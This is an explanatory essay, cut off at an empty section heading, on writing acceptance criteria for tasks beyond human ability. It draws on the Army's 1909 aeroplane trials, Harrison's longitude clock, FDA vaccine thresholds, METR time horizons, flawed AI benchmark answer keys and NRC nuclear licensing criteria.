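# Writing acceptance criteria for tasks beyond any human's ability to perform

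## What do acceptance criteria lose when no human can do the task?

Acceptance criteria are the conditions that work must meet before the buyer takes it, pays for it or relies on it. Builders, software firms and government agencies write them into contracts, ideally before the work starts, to prevent disputes over whether it is finished. NASA's *SWE-034*, a rule on accepting software, uses the definition from an international standard, which describes them as the conditions a system must meet before its customer, its user or another authorized party will accept it. Acceptance has legal weight. Under FAR's *Part 46* (2026), the quality-assurance chapter of the US federal purchasing rules, it is the act by which an official takes ownership of goods for the government or approves a service as performance of the contract.

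A usable acceptance criterion needs a condition and a way to decide whether it has been met. Buyers usually base both on similar work that somebody has already done. They can't do this when they ask an AI system for something nobody has done or could do. Here, a task is superhuman when no person or team can perform it to the required standard, though people may still be able to check parts of the result.

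### An ordinary order

A family ordering central heating for an old house could write a design specification, which fixes how the installer must build the system, such as with a 24-kilowatt boiler, eleven radiators of stated sizes and copper pipe of a stated bore. Or they could write a performance specification, which fixes the result and leaves the method to the installer. It might require every listed room to hold 20 °C when it is −5 °C outside. The Defense Standardization Program, the US military's office for such documents, includes both the required results and the criteria for verifying compliance in its definition of a performance specification. The program also allows requirements about how the item connects to its surroundings, so the family's order could require the boiler to run on the existing gas supply and still be a performance specification.

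The choice between a design specification and a performance specification affects who bears the risk. *Strategies for Implementing Performance Specifications*, a National Academies guide for construction managers, summarises US case law as giving relief to a contractor who follows the owner's design if the design does not work, while a contractor who accepts a performance specification must reach the result whatever it costs. A buyer who could not do the work is in no position to dictate the steps, so the order for a superhuman task has to be mostly a performance specification. Its usefulness then depends almost entirely on the part about verifying compliance.

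Verification shows that the work meets its stated requirements, and validation shows that it serves the need behind them. The NASA Systems Engineering Handbook frames verification as the question "Was the end product realized right?" and validation as "Was the right end product realized?" Suppose the family wanted the grandmother to sleep in the attic, but the order listed only the rooms on the two lower floors. The heating passes verification because every listed room reaches 20 °C, but it fails validation because the grandmother is cold in the attic.

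Engineers verify by four standard methods. Inspection is looking at the thing. Demonstration is using it to show that it does what the requirement asks, without gathering detailed data. Test is using it under controlled conditions and measuring. Analysis is calculating or modelling, generally because the finished product is not available. A verification plan assigns each requirement a method, a pass mark (the measured value at which the criterion counts as met) and a person who decides. For the heating it might look like this:

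| Requirement | Method | Pass mark | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boiler has a pressure relief valve | Inspection | Valve present, rating legible | Gas engineer |
| Anyone in the house can adjust the heat | Demonstration | The grandmother does it unaided | The family |
| Each listed room holds 20 °C | Test, with thermometers logging for a day | Never below 19.5 °C after warm-up | Surveyor |
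| The same holds at −5 °C outside | Analysis, because handover is in October | Calculated output exceeds heat loss by 10% | Surveyor |

Systems engineers call this kind of table a verification matrix. *Acceptance Criteria (glossary)* (2025), an entry in SEBoK, the profession's online reference work, recommends using one to make clear the terms on which the buyer will accept delivery.

### What the house next door was doing

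The family could fill in that table because other people have heated other houses. The warm house next door is a human reference performance, meaning a human result on the same task. It serves four separate purposes, which are easy to confuse because in ordinary life one house serves them all.

A human who can do the task proves that it is possible. Without that proof, when a delivery fails, the buyer cannot tell whether the supplier is bad or the order was impossible. Courts consider the same evidence when a contractor claims that a specification was impossible to meet. The factors that the National Academies list include whether any other contractor managed to comply and whether the work was beyond the state of the art. For a superhuman task, no human contractor could have complied, and the work is beyond the human state of the art by definition. Usually the buyer and the supplier can only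 guess whether the task is possible, though mathematics occasionally proves that it is. For example, a number that a computer has shown not to be prime must have factors, even if nobody has found them.

Human performance suggests a pass mark, but it is a poor guide to how good a result could be. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment, reports that Go masters had thought themselves one or two stones short of perfect play (a stone is the unit of handicap), and raised the figure to three or four after playing the program AlphaGo. A buyer of Go programs who had asked for "as good as the best human" would have set the mark far too low. Of the four jobs, this one is the easiest to replace, because a pass mark can come from the need instead, as with the grandmother, who requires 20 °C whatever the neighbours have managed.

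The neighbour's system can also supply an answer key, a set of trusted answers for grading the work. In acceptance testing as NASA describes it, the team compares the results it obtains with the results it expected, and the product passes if the two match or fall within an agreed tolerance. If nobody can produce the expected results, the team has nothing to compare its own results with.

Finally, the judge learns from human work what errors look like. A plumber who has fitted a hundred systems knows which joints leak and that a radiator cold at the top has air in it. The verification plan doesn't include this knowledge but depends on it, because no list of conditions covers every possible error. Procurement officers rely on it too. For complex items, whose quality is not fully visible in the finished product, FAR calls for measurements and tests throughout purchasing, manufacture and assembly.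 These checks work if someone can recognise a sound intermediate step.

### When the answer key is one person's answer

Answer keys cause problems well before a task exceeds human ability. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents build the seven stages of software that turn videos of fruit flies into statistical findings about how controlling neurons with light changes behaviour. Scientists already do all seven. Some stages had trusted labels, and an agent passed those if its score against the labels was close enough to the scientist's, or higher by any margin.

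Three stages had no such labels: aligning the flies' tracks to a common coordinate system, computing features of behaviour, and running the final statistical tests. There the scientist's own solution became the key. The general rule was that an agent passed only if every one of its outputs lay within a tolerance ε of the scientist's:

max |agent − scientist| ≤ ε

This rule penalises improvement past a certain point. Suppose an output has a true value that nobody knows. The gap between the agent's answer and the scientist's is at least the scientist's error minus the agent's error, so an agent fails if its error is smaller than the scientist's by more than ε. Even an agent that is exactly right fails if the scientist is off by more than ε. A pass guarantees only that the agent's error is no larger than the scientist's error plus ε. The rule measures how closely the agent's answer matches a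 scientist's, which is a good proxy for correctness as long as the scientist is nearly right.

Sometimes the scientist's reference was wrong. Agents kept failing the alignment stage on particular recordings until a closer look showed that the reference solution had flipped coordinates. In the feature stage, Horstmann and colleagues found a bug in the reference code, errors in the scientist's definitions that had survived several rounds of peer review, and two criteria that were too strict. Doubling the tolerances left 92% of 96 verdicts unchanged, and halving them left 88% unchanged. This suggests that the verdicts don't depend much on the exact tolerance, but the test can't reveal a wrong reference because it used the same references throughout.

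One stage, which divides each leg's motion into swing and stance, had a better rule. The agent's output still had to agree with the scientist's program, but the required agreement was 95% of the program's own accuracy against hand-made labels. If the program were 90% accurate, an agent would need 85.5% agreement. An agent that reproduced the hand labels perfectly would agree with the program about 90% of the time and pass. The rule allows more disagreement when the program is less accurate, but measuring that accuracy requires trusted labels, which are missing for a superhuman task.

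Physicists have met the same problem with answers they had worked out themselves. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists, asking for solutions that were "simple to verify but difficult to guess". A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access and computing tools, got 49 right at an average cost under $3 each. Several more of its answers were marked wrong at first, but when the specialists looked again they found subtle mistakes in their own solutions. In every such case the agent's answer proved correct.

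In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists trace the source of 308 apparent model errors on six physics benchmarks. In 194 cases the question or its reference solution was defective. In 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer; one automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18. Only 19 were real mistakes by the model. For four of the benchmarks, the audit covered only questions that a strong model had failed on every attempt. The figures therefore show how often the model was right or the question was broken when the two disagreed, not how many of a benchmark's questions are bad. Such disagreements lead buyers to reject work.

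As suppliers improve, the answer key is wrong in a larger share of their disagreements with it. Suppose a key is wrong on 50 questions in 1,000, and the key and the supplier never make the same mistake. A supplier who errs on 200 questions will disagree with the key about 240 times, and the key will be wrong in about 50 of those. A supplier who errs on 10 will disagree about 60 times, and the key will still be wrong in about 50, so a mismatch is then more likely to reveal an error in the key than one by the supplier.

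When there is a mismatch, NASA tells its teams to stop and work out whether the product or the verification is at fault. Chandra's specialists could do this because they could redo the calculation, but nobody can redo the work in a superhuman task. Even where people can, rechecking only where the answer key and the supplier disagree will miss any mistake they share.

The fly study also suggests how hard it is to check work without knowing what errors look like. For the stage that tracks the flies' bodies, the agents had no labels and no score. Scientists in that position overlay the computed positions on the video and see the mistakes. The agents sometimes made such images too, but all twelve attempts failed, and in six of the eight attempts with more than one version, the agent submitted something worse than an earlier version. On a stage with a numerical error measure, the agent submitted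 its best version in nine of the eleven attempts with more than one version. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer models have since overtaken, so the scores are dated. But a human buyer of superhuman work will be in the same position as those agents, able to look at the result but without the experience needed to recognize its errors. Some human experience will still carry over. Arbital notes that a system can be far above human level and still make moves that a human master can see are wrong. Such a mistake is good grounds for rejecting the work, though failing to find one is only weak evidence that the work is sound.

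### Cannot do, cannot do in time, cannot check

People use "no human can do it" to describe several different situations, and the criteria should differ for each. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any one physicist could attempt more than a fraction of their 50 problems. But the answers came from a team of specialists who solved them, so the set is beyond any individual without being superhuman.

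Other work is out of reach only because of a deadline. No team could translate ten million pages by Friday, but a few translators could do 200 randomly chosen pages at their own pace. The human reference can then still do all four of its jobs on the sample, and the buyer can use the sample to estimate the quality of the rest. A buyer should check whether people could do a sample of the work before treating a task as superhuman.

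Being unable to do a task is different from being unable to check the result. No person can find the two prime factors of a suitably chosen 600-digit number, but anyone with a laptop can multiply two proposed factors and compare the product with the original number. A team of programmers, on the other hand, can write a large program that nobody can show to be free of faults. Acceptance is hard when people can neither do the work nor check it.

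### How the result can become known

For someone writing criteria for a superhuman task, how anyone could tell that the result is good matters more than the task's subject. There are four main ways to tell, and one task may need several of them. For example, a laboratory can confirm the structure of an AI-designed drug, but only a trial can estimate its effect, and doctors will have to argue about its place in medical practice.

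The easiest case is a result that comes with a certificate, which is extra information that lets a less capable party check it. A number's prime factors serve as their own certificate, and so does a proof written for a computer to check. The buyer can check such results without an answer key or any experience of doing the work. The buyer must still validate that the result is the one they needed, since a correct proof of the wrong theorem is useless to them.

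Other results can be judged by an observable outcome, such as whether a room gets warm. The US Army bought its first aeroplane from the Wright brothers after watching it fly, and the observers didn't need to be able to design a wing. But an outcome may come decades after payment, as with a store for nuclear waste, or only in the emergency for which the buyer ordered the system.

Some results can be judged only statistically. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain and it rains, the forecast was neither right nor wrong, but over a thousand such days it should rain on about 300. The buyer accepts a rate of success, knowing that some individual results will be bad. The pass mark means little without a sample size.

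That leaves work that people can only judge, such as a long-range plan for a city or a theory of what makes a life go well. The usual remedy is to break a broad requirement into narrower ones. Hollek, Zargham and Kumar (2026) do this in *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* for a chatbot that advises the public during a measles outbreak. They start from the requirement that a reply "must not increase transmission risk", which nobody can check directly, and derive smaller criteria, such as that the chatbot must ask about vaccination when it does not know a person's status. A judge answers each one for a single reply with "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined". The last option is worth copying because it lets judges record that they cannot tell instead of guessing. But deriving good criteria requires knowledge of the subject, and epidemiologists know how measles spreads.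 For superhuman work, the person breaking up the requirement may understand the subject less well than the supplier does, so the delivered work could meet every smaller criterion and still fail the original requirement.

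## How can a capability be specified before anyone has shown it?

On 23 December 1907 the US Army Signal Corps advertised for a flying machine in *Signal Corps Specification, No. 486*. The Army owned no aeroplane, and hardly anyone in Washington had seen one fly, so the specification had to describe a capability the Army knew only from reports.

### The Army orders an aeroplane

The Signal Corps, the Army's communications branch, left the design to the maker. Bidders had to send scale drawings and state the weight, wing area, engine and materials, but the Army prescribed only what the machine had to do. It had to stay up entirely by its motion through the air, without a gasbag. It had to carry two people weighing about 350 pounds together, with fuel for 125 miles, and fly at 40 miles per hour in still air. It also had to stay up for an hour under full control, return to its starting point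 and land in good enough shape to take off again at once.

The Signal Corps also specified how it would measure speed and endurance. The maker had three attempts at each test, within thirty days of delivery and at its own expense. Officers would time the machine from a flying start over a measured course of more than five miles, both against the wind and with it. The Army would pay nothing until the machine had passed. Each bidder had to submit a cheque for a tenth of its price, and the winner had to post a bond for the full price. Officers didn't need to judge from a drawing whether a machine would fly, because a bidder who had only drawings stood to lose money.

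The Army also avoided having to guess exactly how fast a flying machine could go, by asking for prices on a sliding scale. In its contract with Orville and Wilbur Wright the price was $25,000 for 40 miles per hour, and each mile per hour above or below that was worth a tenth of it. For a whole-number speed v between 36 and 44:

price = $25,000 × [1 + 0.1 × (v − 40)]

The Army would pay $15,000 for a machine that reached 36 miles per hour and $35,000 for one that reached 44. With a scale like this, a wrong guess about what is achievable changes the price but doesn't prevent the sale. The guess still matters at the two ends, because the Army would reject a machine that reached only 35 and would pay no more for one that reached 60 than for one that reached 44.

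The Army had not seen a demonstration, but the Wrights had a much better idea of what was achievable. They had been flying since December 1903, and in October 1905 Wilbur covered about 24 miles in under forty minutes over a field near Dayton, Ohio. An AI company that has watched an unreleased model do a job is in the same position when a customer orders that job. Terms like the Army's suit such a seller, who loses little by waiting to be paid.

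Even so, the first attempt failed, as Bradsher recounts from Army records and newspapers in *The United States Army Buys Its First Aeroplane, 1909*. In September 1908 Orville made a series of flights at Fort Myer, Virginia, that met part of the contract. On the 17th, during a last preliminary flight, a propeller cracked and fouled a rudder wire, and the machine crashed from about 125 feet. His passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge, died within hours, and Orville spent seven weeks in hospital.

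The Army could have ended the matter there under the thirty-day rule, but it gave the Wrights another nine months. The Signal Corps badly wanted them to succeed, and its chief complained in his annual report that every first-class power except the United States was equipping itself with an aerial fleet. When officers want a machine to pass, there is good reason to write down the pass mark beforehand and use a stopwatch.

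On 27 July 1909, Orville flew a rebuilt machine with a passenger for 1 hour, 12 minutes and 40 seconds. Three days later he flew the speed course, five miles to a hill outside Alexandria and five miles back. The judges timed him at 37.735 miles per hour out and 47.431 back, an average of 42.583. The Army took possession on 2 August. That autumn, after Wilbur had trained two officers as the contract required, the Army paid $30,000, the contract price plus $5,000 for two full miles per hour above 40.

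The specification called for an average of the time, but the judges averaged the speeds. Dividing the whole distance by the whole time gives only 42.03 miles per hour, because the aeroplane spent longer on the slow leg. The judges' method fits the requirement better because it gives the aeroplane's speed in still air. If that speed is v and a steady wind w blows along the course, the two legs go at v − w and v + w, which average to v. Averaging the time gives v − w²/v, which is always less. Both methods earned the Wrights the price for 42 miles per hour, but under the specification's own wording they exceeded that speed by only 0.03 miles per hour, and falling short would have lost them $2,500.

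The specification also did not say how heavy the passenger in the speed trial had to be. The Wrights took advantage of this by choosing Lieutenant Benjamin Foulois, who later wrote that they picked him for his short stature, light weight and skill with maps. Orville said afterwards that the machine could have reached 45 miles per hour in better conditions, but he declined two more attempts, which could have won him up to $5,000 more. The trial showed that the machine could fly at 42 miles per hour but did not establish its top speed.

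The specification provided trials only for speed and endurance. The Army had to take the other requirements on trust or settle them in some other way.

| Requirement | Trial in the specification | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 40 mph in still air, 36 at the least | Timed course, both directions | 42.583 mph |
| One hour in the air under control, landing fit to fly again | Endurance flight | 1 h 12 min 40 s |
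| Fuel for 125 miles | None | No official flight came near that distance |
| A device for safe descent if the propelling machinery fails | None | A propeller failure had caused the 1908 crash |
| An intelligent man can learn to fly it in a reasonable time | None | One officer flew alone 18 days after lessons began |
| Durability | No such requirement | In poor condition by early 1911 |

The last two results come from the National Museum of the USAF's *Wright Brothers, 1909-1910*. The fourth row is the most troubling because the Army had foreseen the kind of accident that killed Selfridge and had written a requirement about it, but had set no way to decide whether a machine met it. By the definition used here, the requirement was not yet an acceptance criterion. As for durability, the Army had ordered a machine that could pass a month of trials and got one, but Foulois wrecked and rebuilt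 it several times while teaching himself to fly it in Texas.

### Parliament orders a method nobody has

In 1714 the British Parliament offered money for a practical method of finding longitude at sea, which nobody yet had. Sailors could find only their latitude, and ships ran aground because of it. There was some evidence that a solution was possible. The preamble to the Longitude Act, transcribed in Royal Museums Greenwich's *Longitude Act 1*, described the known methods as "true in Theory, though very Difficult in Practice".

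One of those methods used a clock. The Earth turns 360 degrees in 24 hours, or 15 degrees an hour. If a sailor's clock is set to London time and shows four in the afternoon when the sun is at its highest point, the sailor is 60 degrees west of London. In 1714, Isaac Newton told a committee of the House of Commons that nobody had yet made a clock that could keep time at sea despite the ship's motion and changes in temperature, humidity and gravity. Experts could therefore list the causes of error in a device that did not yet exist. A buyer of superhuman work may sometimes be able to do the same, and such a list is a good start on a set of test conditions.

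Parliament set graded pass marks, as the Army did later. A method accurate to within 60 nautical miles would earn £10,000, one accurate to 40 would earn £15,000, and one accurate to 30 would earn £20,000. Thirty nautical miles is half a degree of longitude at the equator, or two minutes of clock time. Over a six-week voyage, that allows an error of less than three seconds a day. The Act also prescribed the trial. Half the reward was due when a majority of the commissioners agreed that the method kept ships safe within 80 miles of the most dangerous shores. The other half was due when a ship had sailed from Britain to a West Indian port chosen by the commissioners without exceeding the permitted error.

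The offer stood for more than twenty years before the commissioners held their first recorded meeting, in 1737. They met to consider a sea clock by John Harrison, a Lincolnshire carpenter who had taught himself clockmaking. His fourth timekeeper, a large watch now known as H4, went on trial in November 1761, when his son William sailed with it for Jamaica. When he arrived in January, the watch was 5.1 seconds slow after correction for its regular daily loss, an error of little more than one nautical mile.

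Harrison expected £20,000. The commissioners, by then known as the Board of Longitude, ruled that the voyage had not settled the matter, and they had reasonable grounds. Jamaica's own longitude was not known well enough to check the watch against it, and nobody had agreed in advance how large the daily correction should be. The result might also have been luck, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If a watch gained ten seconds a day for twenty days and then lost ten seconds a day for twenty more, it would be exactly right on arrival, but halfway through the voyage the ship's calculated position would have been off by 50 nautical miles.

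The second trial, to Barbados in 1764, dealt with the first two objections. The Board sent the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne ahead to establish the island's longitude from the moons of Jupiter, and William declared the watch's daily rate in writing before he sailed. After 47 days the watch was wrong by 39.2 seconds, a third of what the Act allowed.

The Board now agreed that the watch had kept time within the limit, but it still did not pay in full. A single watch that had taken an elderly man years to make could not guide a navy. Under a new Act in 1765, Harrison would receive half of the £20,000 for explaining the watch to a panel of experts, and the other half only once more timekeepers of the same kind had been shown to work. Harrison thought that Parliament had changed the terms after he had met them, and the 1714 Act's wording about the voyage gave him a strong case. But that Act also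 required the method to be "practicable and useful at sea", and the Board could fairly reply that a method nobody else could use was neither. The dispute arose because the 1714 Act specified the required accuracy to the mile but did not define usefulness.

The choice of judges made it worse. Maskelyne became Astronomer Royal in 1765, which gave him a seat on the Board, and he was the leading advocate of a rival method based on the position of the moon. He tested H4 at Greenwich for ten months and reported that a ship could not depend on it for a West Indies voyage. Harrison accused him of bias. The best evidence that the watch could be reproduced came from a copy by another maker, Larcum Kendall, which kept excellent time on James Cook's voyage of 1772 to 1775. By the time Cook returned, Parliament had granted Harrison, aged 80, a further £8,750. In 1774 it rewrote the offer in a new Act,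 which, according to a bookseller's description on AbeBooks, halved the rewards and set out the trials for timekeepers in great detail.

A buyer could avoid much of this quarrel by deciding early whether they want a single result or a system that can keep producing results. One success is enough for someone who wants one theorem proved. But for a system that will read hospital scans every day, one success, like the voyage to Jamaica, is not enough. The contract has to state how many more successes are required, under what conditions, and whether anyone else must be able to get the same performance from the system.

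### Pass marks without a human score

A pass mark for work that no person has done can come from what the buyer needs, from the best existing alternative, or from a proven limit on how good any result could be. Neither 40 miles per hour nor 30 nautical miles was a measure of human performance.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took its pass mark for COVID-19 vaccines from need. FDA's *Development and Licensure of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020), issued in June of that year, came out when the agency had licensed no such vaccine and accepted no laboratory measurement as a predictor of protection. Makers had to show directly that a vaccine protected people. The measure was efficacy, the proportion by which the vaccine reduces the rate of disease:

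efficacy = 1 − (rate among the vaccinated ÷ rate among those given a placebo)

*Adaptive treatment allocation and selection in multi-arm clinical trials* reports that Moderna's trial had 185 cases in the placebo group and 11 in a vaccine group of the same size. The vaccine's efficacy was therefore 1 − 11/185, or about 94%.

The FDA wanted a vaccine's estimated efficacy to be at least 50%, and the lower end of the confidence interval, the range of true efficacies reasonably compatible with the data, to be above 30%. The second requirement made a vaccine less likely to pass by luck, which the Board of Longitude had also worried about. Fleming, Krause and colleagues (2021), in *COVID-19 vaccine trials*, calculate that an estimate of exactly 50% only just clears the 30% bound when it rests on 150 cases, so a trial with fewer cases would need a higher estimate to pass. They explain that the regulators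 chose these figures to ensure that a vaccine in wide use would do more good than harm. Nobody needed to know what a vaccine could achieve in order to set these thresholds, and the first two vaccines to report results had estimated efficacies of 94% to 95%.

A pass mark based on need depends on a judgement about that need, which can be disputed or revised. Experts disagreed over whether the FDA's 50% efficacy threshold for COVID-19 vaccines was too low or too demanding, as Heidt reported in *FDA to Require 50 Percent Efficacy for COVID-19 Vaccines*. Some regulators accepted a lower bound of 20%, according to *Safety and efficacy of the ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 vaccine (AZD1222) against SARS-CoV-2*. The method for calculating the bound must also be specified, because statisticians have several and the choice can change the verdict, according to *Confidence interval estimation for vaccine efficacy against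 COVID-19*. Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Vaccine Should Demonstrate At Least 50% Effectiveness, US FDA Says* had called the 50% figure an apparent precedent, but the FDA later dropped it, and the updated guidance asked makers only to justify their estimates and intervals appropriately.

A floor also gives the supplier no reason to exceed it. The Army's sliding price is one remedy. The problem matters most when the first accepted product becomes the standard for its successors. *COVID-19 Vaccines* cautions that too low a criterion for the first generation can affect the next.

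The second source is the best existing alternative. A buyer commissioning an AI model to forecast hurricanes could require it to predict the paths of a season's storms more accurately than the official forecasts do. The buyer can set this pass mark without knowing how good a forecast could be, and can check the predictions against the paths the storms actually take.

But a forecast can beat the alternative and still not be good enough to justify evacuating a town. The alternative can also change. If the official forecasters start to use the new model, their forecasts will get closer to it, and the model's lead could shrink without the model getting any worse. A contract that uses this kind of pass mark should probably name a fixed version of the alternative.

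Fleming and colleagues describe a less obvious danger. Suppose an established vaccine is 95% effective over two months but 88% effective over six, and researchers test a new vaccine against it for six months. If the new one is only 30% effective, its recipients fall ill at 0.70/0.12, or about 5.8 times, the rate of those given the old one. Researchers who assume that the old vaccine still has its two-month efficacy will calculate that the new one lets through 5.8 × 0.05, or 29%, of the cases there would be without vaccination, and will credit it with 71% efficacy. Their comparison of the two vaccines is sound, but they are wrong to assume that the old one's record under one set of conditions holds under another.

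"As good as" also needs a definition. Under one margin that Fleming and colleagues consider, a new vaccine could count as being as good as an established one that had shown 95% efficacy, even with 21 cases among its recipients compared with 13 among recipients of the established vaccine.

The third source is a proved limit. Suppose a shipper's goods would fill 9.3 containers by volume. No loading plan can use fewer than ten, so a plan that uses ten is as good as any plan could be, and the shipper can accept it without knowing how the planner found it. The same reasoning works when a result comes close to the limit without reaching it. Let B be a proved lower limit on the cost, R the cost of the delivered result, and O the unknown cost of the best possible one. Then B ≤ O ≤ R, and so

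(R − O)/O ≤ (R − B)/B

A result 3% above the limit is therefore at most 3% worse than the best possible. This is an unusually strong guarantee for a superhuman task, because it covers any result a human or machine could ever produce.

However, the limit may be far from anything achievable. Twelve crates that each take up 60% of a container have a total volume of 7.2 containers, so the limit by volume is eight containers. But no two crates fit into one container, so the best possible plan uses twelve. A contract that required a result within 10% of the limit would reject that plan. Physical limits can have the same problem. When it is −5 °C outside and 20 °C inside, thermodynamics allows a heat pump to deliver nearly twelve units of heat for each unit of electricity, but a good domestic one delivers about three. In that case, the limit is mostly useful for ruling out impossible claims, such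 as a heat pump that delivers fifteen. Many tasks have no known limit, since nobody can prove how good a cancer treatment or a city plan could be.

### When the scale is made of people

Much of the measurement of AI still depends on human scores, and the difficulties with this are becoming clear. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. It calls this length the system's time horizon. On METR's original tasks, the time horizon of the leading models doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026),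 which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. The full title of METR's report also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

One reason is that the scale needs people who can finish the tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and notes that no human succeeded on some tasks, so METR had to estimate how long a person would take. He tried several ways of allowing for the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That uncertainty is tolerable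 for someone tracking the pace of progress, but it is a problem for a buyer, because a pass mark such as "a horizon of 20 hours" refers to the level.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model had nearly exhausted the set of tasks. That evidence could not have settled whether the model met a contract requiring 20 hours. The units are also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for the systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

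METR also gave models work that only people can grade. Newsroom America describes a task in which models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score. The staff considered none of the designs useful, though they rated newer models "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year before. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish. The bar here is the opinion of METR's staff, which is a reasonable standard while they can recognize a good test but becomes doubtful if models ever design better tests than they do.

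Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, argues that this will happen in many fields without anyone noticing. He imagines someone in 1970 deciding to measure chess programs by having grandmasters grade their moves. The method would work for decades. By the late 1990s, the moves grandmasters approved would not always be the winning ones, and ten years later the grades would be meaningless. Chess programs can instead be measured by having them play each other, but most work has no such contest. On an exam, a system barely good enough for full marks gets the same score as one far beyond that level.

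A buyer can often accept that. If the pass mark is based on what the buyer needs, two systems with full marks are both acceptable. The difference between them matters only to someone who must choose one or would pay more for the better one, and to anyone worried about what a very capable system might do, as Manheim is. The speed trial at Fort Myer had no top score. The Army's price scale stopped at 44 miles per hour, but its stopwatches could have timed a machine flying at 60. Where there is a choice, an open-ended measure is better than an exam, even if the payment is capped.

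Manheim also gives a medical example of an answer key that marks a better answer wrong. Suppose a model finds cancer on a scan that doctors have labelled clear, and loses marks for a false alarm. A year later, some of those patients may develop a tumour that anyone can see. This would show that the model had been right, but only if somebody compared the new diagnoses with the old false alarms, and Manheim doubts that anyone would. The problem is worse for treatments. If a model recommends a drug that doctors believe to be harmful, they will refuse to give it, so nobody will find out whether it would have worked.

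## How can compliance be shown when the full test cannot be run?

Some requirements have no practical test. A nuclear reactor must survive an earthquake that may never happen, and a space telescope must focus in orbit, where nobody can repolish its mirror. Engineers replace such a requirement with smaller claims that people can check, and add an argument that the requirement holds if all the claims do. The surveyor did this on a small scale for the family's heating plan, relying on a calculation for −5 °C instead of waiting for a cold day. The argument was that a house stays warm if its heating supplies more heat than the house loses.

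The plan goes wrong if a claim is false, for instance because the surveyor mistyped the thickness of a wall, or if every claim is true but the argument left something out, such as an open chimney. Checking the wall again would not reveal the chimney. Surveyors know to look for chimneys because they have seen many houses, but a buyer of superhuman work has no such experience.

### Criteria fixed before the plant exists

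Before a company spends billions building a nuclear plant, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) settles what the company will have to show to be allowed to load fuel. One licence covers both building and running the plant, and it lists the "inspections, tests, analyses, and acceptance criteria". NRC's *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document* explains that by law the criteria must be "necessary and sufficient" for reasonable assurance that the company has built the plant, and will run it, as the licence and the rules require.

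Each entry in the list gives a commitment, a check and a criterion. NRC's *Attachment 1 to License Amendment No. 30* reprints some entries for Unit 3 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Three of them support a single commitment that certain equipment in the steam generator system can withstand the earthquake assumed in the design and still perform its safety function.

| Check | Criterion | What it adds to the argument |
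|---|---|---|
| Inspect where the equipment stands | It is on the "nuclear island", the buildings that share the reactor's foundation | Engineers have calculated the shaking there |
| Test specimens, analyse the design, or both | A report concludes that the equipment can withstand the design earthquake | Equipment of this type survives that shaking |
| Look for a report on the equipment as installed | The report concludes that the equipment and its anchoring fall within the tested or analysed conditions | The installed equipment is like the equipment in the tests |

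The third entry is easy to forget, but it matters because a valve that survives in a laboratory may still tear loose in the plant if the builders used weaker bolts. Two of the three criteria require only that a report exists and reaches the right conclusion, so they are only as reliable as the people who wrote the reports. All three take the strength of the design earthquake as given.

Another commitment is that a tank must hold enough water to cool the containment, the shell around the reactor, from the end of the third day after an accident to the end of the seventh. The criterion is that the tank's volume exceeds 780,000 gallons, which anyone who can measure a tank can check. A neighbouring entry requires each pump to deliver at least 100 gallons a minute to the containment and, at the same time, 35 to the pool of used fuel. Over four days, or 5,760 minutes, that comes to 135 × 5,760 =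 777,600 gallons, just under the required volume. Neither check shows whether 100 gallons a minute would keep the containment cool, and the evidence for that is the designers' calculations. In an early paper on these criteria, NRC staff planned to set numbers only where failing to meet them would clearly show that the builder had not carried out the design properly.

Unit 3's licence began with 875 entries, and amendments that merged some and removed duplicates left 398. As the Southern Nuclear Operating Company completed each entry, it sent NRC a notice explaining how it had met the criterion. NRC staff reviewed every notice, but only to see whether the explanation was sufficient and matched the licence. Inspectors checked a selected sample to see whether the work had been done as described. On 29 July 2022 the company reported that every entry was complete. On 3 August, according to NRC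 (2022), the staff found that the plant met all the criteria, mainly on the basis of the company's notices and NRC's own inspections. The staff could decide within five days because they had been judging entries throughout construction.

Much of the evidence therefore came from the supplier, and the inspections showed how far NRC could trust it. *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report* (NRC, 2024) records that inspectors spent 29% more than the 15,000 hours planned for direct inspection of Unit 3's entries. They found that some safety-related cables in switchgear cabinets were less than the required inch from other cables, a fault the company had to resolve before it could load fuel (NRC, 2021).

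The two sides read some criteria differently, even though the criteria had been written years ahead. Some used undefined terms, and some were stricter than they needed to be. NRC staff found it useful to walk through with the company how it planned to meet a criterion before it did the work. A buyer of AI work could do the same with a small trial job, which would probably reveal which contract terms had no agreed meaning.

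### When the design is not settled

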